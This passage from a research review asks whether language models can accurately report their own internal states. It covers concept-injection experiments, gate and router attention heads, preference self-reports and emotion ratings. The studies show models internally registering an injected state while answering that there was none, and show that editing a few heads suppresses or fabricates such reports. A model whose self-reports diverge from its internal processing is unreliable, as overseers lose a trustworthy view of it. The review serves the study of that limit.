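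### A "yes" that fades before the answer

Lindsey's success rates are based on what Claude wrote, but a model might contain a signal of the injection that doesn't appear in its answer. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) looked for such a signal in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model with 64 layers.

The researchers also made the task harder by removing the pattern before they asked the question. They added it to layers 21 to 42 only while Qwen processed an opening message and a fixed reply. As a model reads, it stores part of its processing of each token for later tokens to draw on, so Qwen could detect the injection only from the traces left in storage. The researchers then began Qwen's reply with "The answer is" and measured the probability that the next word would be "yes". They repeated this for nine concepts, with ten versions of each pattern.

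Given a plain description of the experiment, Qwen answered "yes" with a probability of 0.3 per cent after an injection and 0.2 per cent without one so, judging by its answers, it could not tell whether there had been an injection.

The researchers then applied the logit lens to the earlier layers. A difference between injected and control trials appeared around layer 48. It was largest around layers 58 to 62, where the probability of "yes" after an injection came close to 100 per cent. It then shrank sharply in the last two or three layers. The same rise and fall appeared with different prompts.

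Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found something similar in two much larger open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. They looked only at trials where the model had wrongly answered that it detected nothing. In the middle layers, the odds of "yes" over "no" were often 10 to 1,000 times those on control trials, and the difference shrank in the late layers. When they asked ordinary questions whose answer was no, an injection lowered the odds of "yes", so the signal in the middle layers is unlikely to be a general bias towards "yes".

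Of all the experiments on self-reports, these come closest to the Moon case. As with Kaufman's halfway settings, a measure that doesn't depend on the usual answer gives a different result. But the last layers are part of how the model arrives at an answer, and they may be weighing the signal against other evidence, so a "yes" at layer 60 is not a finished judgement that they then hide.

### Better access or a readier "yes"

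Pearson-Vogel and colleagues got Qwen to report far more injections by adding a document to the prompt. The document argued that models can introspect, explained how stored activations make this possible, and included the summary of Lindsey's paper. The probability that Qwen answered "yes" rose to 39.9 per cent after an injection, but only to 0.8 per cent without one.

Giving a model a document that says it can introspect might make it more likely to say yes whether or not a state was planted. Signal detection theory can test this, because d′ measures how well the answers distinguish the two kinds of trial and c measures reluctance to say yes. The values below are calculated from the published rates.

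| Prompt | "Yes" after injection | "Yes" without injection | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No document | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.13 | 2.81 |
| Document on introspection | 39.9% | 0.8% | 2.15 | 1.33 |

Qwen answered "yes" more readily, but it also got much better at distinguishing trials with an injection from those without. If only its threshold for saying "yes" had changed, a hit rate of 39.9 per cent would have come with a false-alarm rate of about 35 per cent. If half of the trials had injections, a "yes" given with the document would be right about 98 per cent of the time, and a "no" about 62 per cent.

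The calculation assumes that the evidence for an injection varies as much on injected trials as on control trials. If the evidence varied much less on injected trials and usually fell just short of the cut-off, a small shift in the cut-off could produce the same jump in hits. The answers alone can't rule this out.

In a second test, the researchers gave Qwen a numbered list of the nine concepts, in a new order each time, and asked which one they had injected. They measured how much information its choice gave about the injected concept, from 0 bits if the two were unrelated to log₂(9), or 3.17 bits, if Qwen always chose correctly. At layer 62, the document raised the result from 0.61 to 1.05 bits. Readiness to say yes cannot explain this increase, because Qwen answered with numbers and the list had no "no injection" option.

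So the document probably improved Qwen's access to the injected concept as well as making it more likely to say yes. The improvement was uneven across concepts. Qwen answered "programming" in 99.7 per cent of the trials where that was correct, but it also gave that answer in 43 per cent of all trials, when it was correct in only one ninth of them. It answered "truth" in another 32 per cent and almost never identified cats or bread.

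The document had the opposite effect on Llama-3.3-70B. The model's average accuracy over injected and control trials fell from 75.2 per cent without the document to 37.9 per cent with it, because the model now said yes on 97 per cent of control trials. These figures imply that it said yes on only about 73 per cent of injected trials, so a "yes" was weak evidence that nothing had been injected. The document mainly changed how readily this model said yes.

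The content of the document did not always matter either. Every document the researchers tried, including meaningless filler and a piece about gardening, raised Qwen2.5-72B's accuracy from 55 per cent to at least 79. The smaller Qwen did best, at 84 per cent, when it was given only filler and asked whether some concept seemed "particularly salient". A model could answer that question because the concept is influencing its processing, without detecting that anyone put it there. The smaller Qwen also reached 84 per cent when the researchers falsely told it that they had retrained its weights, so it evidently could not tell what they had done to it.

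Ordinary questions may also be too easy to serve as a control for a bias towards "yes". Injections hardly affected Qwen's answers to questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater, but they raised "yes" answers by up to 25.8 percentage points on questions that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids. Lederman and Mahowald used controls closer to the real question. With injections at many of the layers, Qwen3-235B said yes about as often when asked whether another model had received a thought as when asked about itself. Even at one of the better layers, it reported feeling as though it had hands in 29 per cent of its coherent answers. It reported injected thoughts more often than that, so a bias towards "yes" may explain a substantial part of the result, but not all of it.

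### Where the "no" comes from

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, traced the default answer of "no" in another open model, Gemma3-27B. They found features in its later layers that promote "no" and are most active when nobody has injected anything. An injection activates many features in earlier layers, which reduce the activity of the "no" features and allow a "yes". When the researchers reset the top "no" features to their normal values during injections, the detection rate fell from 39.5 to 10.1 per cent.

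The default "no" seems to come from the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Before this training, Gemma said yes on about 40 per cent of injected trials and 42.3 per cent of control trials, so its answers were useless for telling the two apart. After the training, Gemma gave no false alarms and detected some injections. But the same training teaches models to refuse requests and to deny having thoughts. Removing the direction in Gemma's activations associated with refusal raised detection from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent and false alarms from 0 to 7.3 per cent.

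Macar and colleagues also trained a single pattern to improve Gemma's answers and added it on every trial. It raised detection by about 75 percentage points for concepts not used in training, without causing false alarms. Since the pattern was always the same, it could not have indicated which trials contained an injection. Gemma must already have had that information but made little use of it without the pattern.

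### A gate and a router

In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model can tell where a concept pattern has been injected. Their prompt listed ten words with labels, such as the digits 0 to 9. They injected the pattern at one of the words, or at none, and the model had to answer with that word's label or "none". They scored only the first token of the answer, so the model couldn't use its own writing as a clue and nobody had to interpret a free description.

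The researchers tested three small models from the Qwen, LLaMA and Gemma families. Averaged over six sets of labels, the models chose the right word in 54, 44 and 66 per cent of the trials with an injection, where guessing among the ten words would give 10 per cent. These rates would be lower for ordinary concepts, because the researchers searched the models' vocabularies for the 300 concepts that worked best. LLaMA named a word in 37 per cent of the trials without an injection.

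The researchers then looked for the attention heads responsible and found two groups. One group, which they called gate heads, influences whether the model reports a position at all. To find them, they trained a search procedure to pick the 32 heads with the greatest effect on this choice. They ran each model on the same prompt with and without an injection and copied these heads' outputs from one run into the other.

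| Model | "None" after an injection | The same, with gate outputs from the run without one | Names a position without an injection | The same, with gate outputs from the injected run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.7% | 81.5% | 10.6% | 41.8% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 25.3% | 60.7% | 37.2% | 69.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 23.8% | 80.7% | 12.2% | 62.6% |

Changing about 3 or 4 per cent of a model's heads could suppress most reports of real injections, or produce reports of injections that had not happened. Random sets of 32 heads from the same layers had smaller effects.

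The other group, the router heads, affects which position the model names. Each model has only one or two of them, in a later layer. The researchers combined gate outputs from a run with an injection at one position, such as word 2, with router outputs from a run with an injection at another, such as word 7. The models named the router's position in 38 to 40 per cent of these trials and the gate's position in 3 to 5 per cent. Most of the other answers were "none".

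In a further test, the researchers injected a concept at one word and made the router heads attend to the token after a different word. Qwen then named the wrong word in 63 per cent of trials and LLaMA in 70 per cent, and each named the right word in less than 4 per cent. The effect was weaker in Gemma, which named the wrong word in 36 per cent of trials and the right word in 28 per cent.

The most informative trials were those in which the router heads carried the location of an injection but the researchers had reset the gate heads. The models answered "none" in 54 to 76 per cent of these trials, far more often than after an ordinary injection. So a model can have information about where an injection happened and still report that there was none. Qwen2.5-Coder showed the same kind of gap, but here the researchers could produce it by changing known components.

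### Detecting anything unusual

Singh and colleagues accept that these reports depend on something inside the model, but question what the reports are about. In Lindsey's experiment, something unusual happens on every injected trial and on no control trial, so a model that detects anything unusual would give the same answers as one that detects injections specifically.

Singh and colleagues therefore added trials in which they changed only the prompt, which opened with a statement that the model was obsessed with some concept and that everything it wanted to say related to it. They did not alter the activations, so the correct answer was that there was no injection. They report that four open models often answered that there was one. Two of these, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B, had matched Claude's pattern on the original task, with few false alarms and a fair number of detections.

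They then added a third possible answer, that someone had manipulated the text. Llama performed near chance and mostly reported an injection regardless of what had happened. Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened, so its failure looks more like a response bias than confusion between an injection and manipulated text.

These results show that Lindsey's low false-alarm rate applies only to control trials where nothing odd has happened. It doesn't show that a "yes" is reliable when a strange prompt could also explain it. But a model that mistakes the source of a thought may still have detected the thought. Singh and colleagues point out that a system could monitor its own states without knowing where they came from, and that models could probably learn to tell the two manipulations apart.

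Several other results suggest that the models do more than notice that something is unusual. Zou and colleagues replaced the concept patterns with random ones of the same size, and the models named a position no more often than when nothing had been injected. They conclude that the models respond to what is injected and not merely to a disturbance. This rules out the possibility that the models detect only the size of a change. It doesn't answer Singh and colleagues' objection, because an instruction to be obsessed with bread also puts a meaningful concept into a model's activations, and random patterns don't. Lindsey found that Claude could detect random patterns too, in 9 of 100 trials, but only when they were much stronger.

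An experiment by Lederman and Mahowald comes closer to answering the objection. Before asking about injected thoughts, they made the model reply to the instructions with a stray word such as "Bread." instead of "Ok." Despite this plainly odd reply, neither of their models ever claimed an injection on trials without one. But a single stray word is a much weaker disturbance than an order to be obsessed, and they tested different models from Singh and colleagues.

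Lindsey also tested whether Claude confuses an injected thought with text. The model read a sentence while Lindsey added an unrelated concept to the activations for those words. All the Claude models could repeat the sentence and name the concept at rates well above chance, so they were not simply treating the concept as another word in the sentence. However, the instructions had told them there were two things to report.

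*Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) applies this idea to vision-language models. The model separately reports the main object in the picture, whether the researchers have injected a concept, and which concept it was. If the picture shows a dog and the researchers inject "bread", a model that gives "bread" as the object has mistaken a planted state for part of the picture. A single question about unusual thoughts would not distinguish this error from a failure to detect the injection.

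### Noticing a thought without knowing its content

Even when a model correctly reports an injection, it may be unable to identify the injected concept. Lederman and Mahowald think that models detect that something has happened and then guess the concept. They tested 821 concepts on two large models, Qwen3-235B and a Llama model. Depending on the layer, Qwen detected between 3.6 and 53.9 per cent of the injections but named the right concept in only 1.3 to 13.9 per cent. Neither model gave a false alarm, although the researchers ran only 30 control trials with Qwen and 50 with Llama.

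When Qwen reported an injection but named the wrong concept, its answer was "apple" 74.8 per cent of the time. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong answer, at 21.3 per cent. Excluding "apple", Qwen's wrong answers were still more concrete and more pleasant than the injected concepts. If the models had partial access to the injected concept, one would expect more near misses, such as "flour" for "bread".

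Three further experiments distinguish detecting an injected thought from naming it. The stray word "Bread." helped the models name an injected concept of bread more than it helped them detect the injection. In Qwen, the largest gains were 17.7 percentage points for naming and 11.4 for detection. When the researchers stopped the injection before Qwen began its answer, Qwen detected about as many injections but mentioned the right concept much less often if the injection was in a middle or late layer. Wrong names appeared about 12 words into the answer, while correct ones appeared later, after about 15 to 43 words, depending on the layer.

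Lederman and Mahowald's explanation is that the injected pattern makes the word it represents more likely as the model writes, as in Lindsey's "love" example. If the pattern is strong enough, it eventually overcomes the tendency to say "apple", and the model gives a correct answer that looks like self-knowledge. Lederman and Mahowald compare the model to the people in Nisbett and Wilson's account, who know that something has affected them and make up a plausible story about what it was.

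Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' test, which used a list of nine concepts, rules out part of this explanation. They removed the pattern before asking, and Qwen had to answer with the concept's number on the list, which changed from trial to trial, so a tendency to write "love" could not have produced the right digit. But the injected concept may have persisted in the stored activations and made one item on the list stand out. They accept that their result doesn't show that Qwen recognised the concept as injected.

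Prompts that helped Qwen2.5-Coder detect injections also tended to help it identify them (a correlation of 0.68), as one would expect if detection and identification relied on the same ability. In the two larger models tested, the correlations were only 0.23 and 0.19, too weak to distinguish from chance.

Macar and colleagues' results mostly support a separation between detecting a planted concept and naming it. Resetting the "no" features cut detection by about three quarters, but it reduced correct naming only from 57.7 to 46.2 per cent when the researchers began Gemma's answer with "yes". Some earlier features, however, respond to particular subjects, such as geological terms when the concept is granite, so information about the content contributes to detection even if the later features reduce it to a choice between "yes" and "no".

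The content of the injected pattern clearly mattered in another experiment, in which Lindsey did not mention injected thoughts to Claude. Lindsey made Claude's reply begin with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and then asked whether Claude had meant to say it. Claude normally said it was an accident. But if Lindsey first added the bread pattern to the activations from before that reply, Claude tended to accept the word as intended. If Claude had only been detecting that something was unusual, it should have become more suspicious of the word, because there were now two odd things instead of one. However, Claude may only have compared "bread" with the activations that came before it, which it could do without recognising them as its own thoughts.

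## Whether a model can report its own preferences, knowledge and ratings

In concept injection, researchers know what a model ought to report because they planted the concept themselves. In ordinary use nothing is planted, and people are more likely to ask a model why it recommended one flat over another, or whether it is answering from memory. To check its answers, researchers need another way to find out the truth.

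### Preferences that common sense cannot supply

A model that says it cares about natural light when choosing a flat may only be repeating what most people care about. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, ruled this out by giving GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini random preferences. They invented 100 decision-makers, each with one kind of decision, such as Macbeth choosing between flats. The options differed in five attributes, and each attribute had a random weight between −100 and 100. Macbeth always took the option with the higher score:

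score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃a₃ + w₄a₄ + w₅a₅

Here each w is a weight and each a is the value of an attribute, converted to a common scale. Suppose Macbeth's weight is 80 for natural light and −60 for ceiling height, and two flats differ only in these attributes. The first flat, with 0.9 for light and 0.8 for ceiling height, gets 72 − 48, or 24 points, from them. The second, with 0.5 and 0.2, gets 40 − 12, or 28 points, so Macbeth chooses the darker flat with the lower ceilings.

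The researchers trained each model on 50 choices by each decision-maker but never showed it the weights. They had it make new choices and calculated from these the weights it was using. The calculated weights correlated with the intended ones at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini, so the training had worked. In separate conversations, where the models could not look back at their choices, the researchers asked the models how heavily they were weighting each attribute.

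The correlation between the reports and the weights the models were using was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. For the original models, which had not learned these preferences, the correlations on the same questions were 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense cannot explain the result. But a correlation of 0.54 means the reports account for only about 29 per cent of the variation in the weights, so a report about a single attribute could easily be wrong.

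Training on correct reports for half of the decision-makers raised the correlations for the other half to 0.74 and 0.75. The highest correlation that Plunkett and colleagues know of in people is about 0.80. The training also raised the correlations for new characters whose preferences the researchers had not set, such as Jean Valjean choosing a cereal, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. For these characters, however, the models could have used common sense to make both the choices and the reports.

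### A fact learned about oneself

People can correctly say that they have blood group A without sensing anything about their blood. A model's reports about Macbeth's preferences might be accurate in a similar way. Training on Macbeth's choices could have taught the model to choose certain flats and, separately, that Macbeth likes light and dislikes high ceilings. When asked how much weight Macbeth gives each feature, the model would retrieve this fact without drawing on the process by which it chooses flats.

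Plunkett and colleagues accept that their training may have produced such a disposition to give accurate reports. The same doubt applies to an earlier experiment in which Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to make risky choices and found that the models then described themselves as risk-seeking. Singh and colleagues add that weights of this kind are stable traits, so a correct report of them does not show that a model can monitor how it reaches a particular answer.

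Researchers could test this after training by changing how the model decides. If they steered it to ignore natural light when choosing for Macbeth, a model that had only stored the weight as a fact would still report 80.

In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) looked instead for parts of a model that contribute to both choosing and reporting. They repeated the experiment with open models from the Qwen3 family, which they trained by adding small sets of weights called adapters. Early in training, the largest model's choices matched the intended preferences well (a correlation of 0.82), but its reports matched its choices poorly (0.25). Later in training, these correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.83, although they had trained the model only on choices. Smaller models also learned to choose well but did not learn to report accurately, and the reports of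 those with 4 and 8 billion parameters correlated negatively with their choices.

Something other than the ability to choose must therefore have changed. When the researchers switched off the adapter layer by layer, they found that the later version of the largest model depended on layers five or six places earlier than the early version did. They suggest that a model can describe a preference only if the preference is available early enough for the parts that produce descriptions to use it. In a model with 14 billion parameters, the researchers trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers, which forced it to store its preferences early. Its reports became markedly more accurate, which supports the suggestion.

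To compare choosing with reporting, Atkinson and colleagues trained 32 pairs of models. Both models in a pair learned the same character's preferences and chose well, but only one reported them accurately. The researchers estimated how much each part of the adapter contributed to the choices (d₁, d₂, …) and to the reports (r₁, r₂, …), and compared the two lists:

similarity = (d₁r₁ + d₂r₂ + …) ÷ [√(d₁² + d₂² + …) × √(r₁² + r₂² + …)]

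The result is 1 if the same parts contribute in the same proportions and 0 if the two patterns are unrelated. It averaged 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the others. The researchers confirmed the difference by switching on only the parts that mattered most for one task and testing the model on the other. Accurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover the same share of the adapter's effect.

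This is evidence that accurate reports and choices can have a common cause, which they would not have if they were stored as two separate lessons. We cannot yet use it to certify an individual model, because the accurate reporters' scores had a standard deviation of 0.26. An accurate reporter one standard deviation below average would score 0.08, the same as an average inaccurate one. All the accurate reporters in this comparison also started from the later stage of training and all the others from the early stage, so some other effect of longer training could have contributed.

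Even if a model's choices and reports have a common cause, that cause could be a stored fact. The model might store "Macbeth likes light" once and use it both to choose a flat and to answer questions about Macbeth. Unlike Claude's explanation of its addition, the report would then depend on something that affects the behavior it describes, but the model would not have observed itself choosing.

### Predicting oneself better than others can

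Another way to test a model's self-knowledge is to compare its predictions about itself with another model's predictions about it. Plunkett and colleagues describe how Felix Binder and colleagues did this in 2024 by training models to predict how they would respond to a prompt without responding to it. Each model predicted its own responses better than other models could, which suggests that it had information about itself that the others lacked.

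Binder and colleagues acknowledge that a model could do this by simulating its answer. Suppose a model must predict whether its reply to "Name an animal" would begin with a vowel. It can generate "elephant" internally and then check the first letter. Another model might have produced "dog", so the first model has an advantage in predicting its own reply. Singh and colleagues accept this as privileged access, but the model doesn't need a representation of its own processing to do it, and it may have no information about why it would choose "elephant".

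In 2025, Siyuan Song, Jennifer Hu and Kyle Mahowald looked for a similar advantage in models' knowledge of language, including grammar. They compared models' stated judgements about language with other evidence of what the models had learned. According to Atkinson and colleagues, the models' apparent advantage in describing themselves came largely from similarity between models. Two models that have learned from similar text will make similar judgements, so one can describe the other's grammar by judging the sentences itself. A model is more similar to itself than to any other model, so it would seem to know itself best even without special access.

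The two results are compatible. Binder's models had practised predicting themselves, so the training may have created their advantage.

### Memory against the prompt

None of these experiments tested whether a model can tell when stored knowledge is dominating its answer. Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) came closer in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, using text instead of pictures. For example, they told Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma-3-27B that, according to an encyclopaedia, Fiat made the Infiniti QX, and then asked who made it. The models had learned in training that the answer was Nissan.

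The researchers first needed a measure of how strongly each answer was present inside the model. While the model reasoned about the question, they recorded its activations at many words and layers. They inserted each recording into a separate run in place of the "x" in "Sure, I'll tell you about x", and let the model continue. If it started talking about Nissan, they counted that recording as containing Nissan:

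dominance of Nissan = recordings that produce "Nissan" ÷ all recordings tested

They calculated the dominance of Fiat in the same way. The measure changed sensibly with the prompt. In both models, the false answer became more dominant relative to the true one when the prompt attributed the false claim to an encyclopaedia instead of an anonymous Reddit post. When the researchers strengthened the answer that a model had not chosen, the final scores moved towards it in 67 to 85 per cent of cases, so the measure reflects something that affects the answer.

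They then tested whether the models could predict these measurements. They sorted the scores into three levels, low, middle and high, numbered 1 to 3. A model saw 30 example questions with their numbers and had to give the right number for new questions. The prompt described the number as a score for the activation of the model's "brain" and did not explain what it measured. The models therefore had to infer what to report, and were never asked directly whether memory or the prompt was dominating.

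The models were right 42 to 54 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. They did worse on questions about ambiguous pronouns, such as what "it" refers to in "The bee landed on the flower because it had pollen". Gemma scored 39 to 43 per cent on these and Llama 34 to 35, which was not reliably better than guessing.

Singh and colleagues asked whether someone could predict the numbers without any information about the model's state. They trained linear probes on only two names from each example, such as "Infiniti QX" and "Fiat", or "Nissan" and "Fiat". The probes received the names' embeddings from before the first layer, without the rest of the prompt, so their input contained no sign that the names were part of a false claim.

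The table gives the percentage of correct predictions and the standard deviation across repeated runs.

| Predictor | Llama, remembered answer | Llama, prompt's answer | Gemma, remembered answer | Gemma, prompt's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 46 ± 2 | 54 ± 5 | 48 ± 2 | 42 ± 4 |
| Probe on the subject and the prompt's answer | 50 ± 3 | 55 ± 3 | 57 ± 2 | 50 ± 2 |
| Probe on the remembered answer and the prompt's answer | 49 ± 2 | 57 ± 2 | 55 ± 2 | 48 ± 1 |

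The probes' averages are higher in all eight comparisons, although the differences from Llama's prompted answers are well within the spread. When Singh and colleagues repeated the test with equal numbers of low, middle and high scores, the accuracy of Llama's prompted answers fell to 39 per cent, while the two probes reached 51 and 54 per cent.

Singh and colleagues suspect that the names indicate how familiar the facts are. A model probably remembers the capital of France more firmly than which network first broadcast an obscure television series. Anyone who knew this could guess that memory would be stronger in the first case, much as Nisbett and Bellows' observers guessed what would make an applicant seem intelligent.

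The probes had the advantage of learning from 450 examples, while the models had only 30, so the comparison doesn't show that the models relied on the names. But the names alone are enough to match the models' performance, so the models' success is no evidence of privileged access.

The test was also difficult because the model had to predict a state it was not currently in. The scores came from an earlier run in which it had reasoned about the question before answering, but in the prediction task it wrote only a number. A model with good access to its current state might therefore still have done badly.

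Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues also kept the words the same and changed only the activations, adding a pattern for the prompt's answer while the model read the question. Gemma's predictions of "high" for that answer rose from 17 to 47 per cent, and its predictions of "low" for the remembered answer rose from 48 to 58 per cent. Llama's predictions moved in the same directions. The reports must therefore depend on something inside the models.

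Singh and colleagues reply that a model could still be making its prediction from the names. Adding a pattern for "Fiat" changes how the model encodes the name, so a prediction based on the name would change too. A better check would alter which answer dominates without changing how the model encodes either name. Lietzow and colleagues found attention heads that determine whether a model gives the remembered colour of a strawberry, and researchers could try switching off heads like these. If the model's predictions changed along with its answers, the names could not easily explain the change in predictions.

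### Ratings of happiness and interest

Researchers sometimes ask a model to rate its own state with a number. In *Don't Ask* (2026), Martorell and Bianchi compared such ratings with the readings of linear probes in eight models of 1 to 27 billion parameters. The probes measured how closely a model's activations matched a state labeled happy, interested, focused or impulsive, based on how the activations differed when the model was told to act that way or the opposite way. These labels refer to patterns in the activations, and Martorell and Bianchi take no position on whether the models feel anything.

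Each model had 100 conversations of ten turns with a simulated user. After every turn, in a separate copy of the conversation, the researchers asked the model to rate, for example, how happy it was from 0 to 9. They calculated the rating from the probabilities the model gave to the ten digits:

rating = 0 × p(0) + 1 × p(1) + … + 9 × p(9)

If the model gave 7 a probability of 60 per cent and 8 a probability of 40 per cent, the rating would be the weighted average, 7.4. This average is more sensitive to small changes than a single digit.

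The ratings were only weakly related to the model's state before the question. When the probe score for the preceding reply was one standard deviation higher, the rating was on average only 0.02 to 0.11 standard deviations higher, depending on the state. Over the ten turns, the probe scores for happiness, interest and focus fell while the ratings for these states rose.

The link was stronger when the researchers read the probe after the question, just before the model answered. Each standard deviation of the probe score then went with a rating 0.09 to 0.33 standard deviations higher. The question had also shifted the probe score by about 3.1 standard deviations, compared with the start of the model's reply to the next ordinary message. A question about the length of the previous reply shifted it just as much, so the shift isn't specific to asking about feelings.

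It is unclear how much of this is a change in the state and how much is preparation for an answer. As Martorell and Bianchi acknowledge, a model about to write "8" for happiness may have activations that resemble those of a happy state for that reason alone. That would make the stronger link less impressive, but either way the rating is a poor guide to the model's state before it was asked.

Steering shows that the ratings depend on these activations. Adding or subtracting the pattern for a state moved the rating of that state in the expected direction in 25 of 32 combinations of model and state. But a rating was most strongly linked to the probe for its own state in only 9 of the 32, where picking one of the four probes at random would give about 8. The models also rated themselves much as they rated the user, so a higher rating for happiness may reflect a cheerful conversation rather than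 the model's own state.

Larger models' ratings for themselves differed more from their ratings for the user, but their ratings did not track the state before the question any better. All the models were smaller than leading commercial systems. The researchers used one wording for each rating and did not let the models reason before answering. Other ways of asking might work better, but they would need the same check.

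When a model answers a question about its state, it could in principle draw on the stored activations from its earlier reply, but Martorell and Bianchi found no strong evidence that the models they tested did so. If someone asks a model that has described a picture whether it relied on the picture or on memory, the answer may therefore depend more on how the model processes that question than on how it produced the description.

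### Training a model to report its routing

Happiness is hard to define in a model, but which expert network processed a word is an undisputed fact. Geiping calls a model's ability to report such facts proprioception, after the human sense of where one's limbs are.

The main model that Geiping trained had 32 experts in each layer that used them, so a random guess about which one ranked highest would be right about 3 per cent of the time. Some experts often handle the same words, and a table of the most common expert for each word and layer was right 19 per cent of the time. After training, the model was right 62 to 72 per cent of the time, depending on the version. On questions that the table got wrong, the model was right 45 to 70 per cent of the time, so it had learned much more than which expert usually handles a word.

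As training changes a model's weights, the model may start sending the same word to a different expert, which would make an answer recorded earlier false. Training on old answers would teach the model to guess from the text, because those answers would no longer match its current state. Geiping therefore took the correct answer from the same run in which the model processed the question.

High accuracy can be misleading, so it is important to compare the trained model with the table of common answers. On a question about how probable the next word was at a middle layer, the trained model and the table were both right about 77 per cent of the time. The model also failed to learn what share of the routing weight went to the leading expert.

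A harder test changes the model's state but not the text, and checks whether the report changes too. Two experts sometimes rank so closely that small rounding differences decide between them, and the winner can depend on whether the model processes one input or several at once. In these cases, the trained model usually named one of the two experts but was effectively guessing which had come first. It may have calculated which experts suited the word without detecting the actual choice, or detected the choice too imprecisely to separate a near tie.

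Geiping also changed the routing artificially. The reports stayed well above chance for most kinds of change, which suggests they depended partly on the actual routing. They failed when a random expert replaced the leading one, the change that would be hardest to guess from the text.

Ethan Perez and Robert Long proposed in 2023 that training models to answer checkable questions about themselves might make their other self-reports more reliable. Plunkett and colleagues found that such training carried over to some extent, but only from one set of preferences to another. Geiping's training did not clearly improve the models' predictions of their own responses in a test like Binder's. Accuracy was 41.3 per cent before training and between 38.4 and 44.5 per cent afterwards, depending on what the models had learned to report.

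The training didn't teach the model to detect planted concepts reliably either. Before training, the model never reported one. After learning to answer questions about its next-word predictions, one version reported a planted concept in 20.6 per cent of the trials that had one and 34.9 per cent of those that did not. It had become more likely to say "yes" but no better at telling the trials apart. A version trained on all twelve kinds of question did slightly better, reporting a concept in 11.5 per cent of the trials that had one and 8 per cent of those that did not.

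## Whether the Moon case carries over to self-reports

Vision researchers hesitate to treat "the horizon Moon looks closer" as a direct reading of what people see. The argument for treating a model's self-reports with the same caution has four premises:

1. A perceiver can be in a state that its report does not match.
2. Stored knowledge can decide the report.
3. The answer alone does not show which source decided it.
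4. The same holds when the thing reported is one's own processing.

Therefore a self-report alone is weak evidence about that processing.

How strong a report is as evidence depends on how much more often the model gives it when it is true than when it is false:

strength = share of trials with the report when the state is present ÷ share when it is absent

A strength of 1 means that the report is no evidence. In Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' experiment, a "yes" from Qwen2.5-Coder had a strength of 1.5 as evidence of an injection, and about 50 after the model had read a document about introspection. Someone who saw only the "yes" could not have known which strength applied.

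### Do Moon viewers misreport what they see?

The Moon is a weak example of a report that fails to match a percept, because researchers still disagree about what people perceive. If McCready is right, people who say the horizon Moon looks "larger and closer" are describing their percept accurately. But when Kaufman's subjects set a point halfway to the Moon, their settings suggested that the horizon Moon looks farther away than people say.

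But the premise needs only one clear case, and there are better ones than the Moon. People who had to assign a race to a plain black square did so, although they can't have seen a race in it. Models that call a blue banana yellow usually have activations that distinguish it from a yellow banana. Both cases would support the premise even if every Moon viewer described what they saw perfectly.

On McCready's theory, the Moon illustrates a different mistake, in which the report is faithful but the listener misunderstands it. This could easily happen with a model. When a model reports uncertainty, a reader may think it nearly produced a different word, when the report reflects how well the answer fits the question.

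### Can knowledge decide the answer without anyone noticing?

The Moon case gives little support to the premise that stored knowledge can determine a report, because knowing the Moon's real distance would not lead viewers to say "closer". GPT-5 is a better example, because it gave the usual answer about the Müller-Lyer lines even after researchers had erased them.

Clore and Proffitt might object that knowledge shapes the percept itself, so an answer influenced by knowledge can still be faithful to the percept. This is hard to rule out in people, but it doesn't explain GPT-5's answer, because the picture contained no lines that knowledge could have made look longer or shorter.

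There are exceptions to the premise that an answer doesn't show its source. Plunkett and colleagues gave GPT-4o random preferences, so its reports of them could not have come from common sense. A series of answers can also reveal more than a single answer. Watanabe reversed the illusions and found that Haiku 5.5 often named the same side anyway. But researchers had to set up these tests in advance, and some ambiguity remained. GPT-4o might have stored its preferences as facts about the characters, and Witt and colleagues' simulated observers gave the same answers whether their perception or their cut-off had shifted.

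People's reports about their own minds can be just as ambiguous. Singh and colleagues cite work by the psychologist Asher Koriat in which people judge how well they will remember something. They seem to do this by looking into their own memory, but they may be going by how familiar the material feels.

### What changes when the report is about oneself

Viewers' knowledge of the Moon's distance is true, so a viewer who answers from it is at least right about the Moon. A model's beliefs about itself may be false, like Claude's belief that it had carried the 1. Even when such a belief is true, it can make a self-report accurate without the report being based on the model's own state.

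Training strongly affects what models say about themselves. In *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report*, Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues (2026) gave 206 models a questionnaire with statements such as "even little things can make me happy". They compared 67 of these models before and after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Agreement with statements about warmth, absorption and meaning was higher after training in 62 of the 67, by an average of 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1.

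Statements about distress differed. In an earlier round with 41 models, the quarter least likely to claim distress and similar states scored 0.19 on the distress statements when answering as themselves, but 0.47 when answering as a simulated person. These models can produce such statements but mostly don't apply them to themselves. The results show that a model's answer depends on its training and on whom it is answering as, but they don't show which answer, if any, is true of the model.

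A more serious difference is that a Moon viewer has a percept to report, while a model may have no internal representation of what it is asked about. Suppose someone asks a model how often it abandons a correct answer when a user disagrees. The true answer depends on what the model would do across many conversations, and its activations during the current conversation may not encode that.

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models to predict such rates for nine kinds of tests and compared the predictions with what the models did. The average correlation was 0.04 when the models had only a description of the situation and 0.24 when they saw the exact test questions. When the question was about "capable AI agents in general" instead of the model itself, the correlation was 0.28, which is not reliably different from 0.24.

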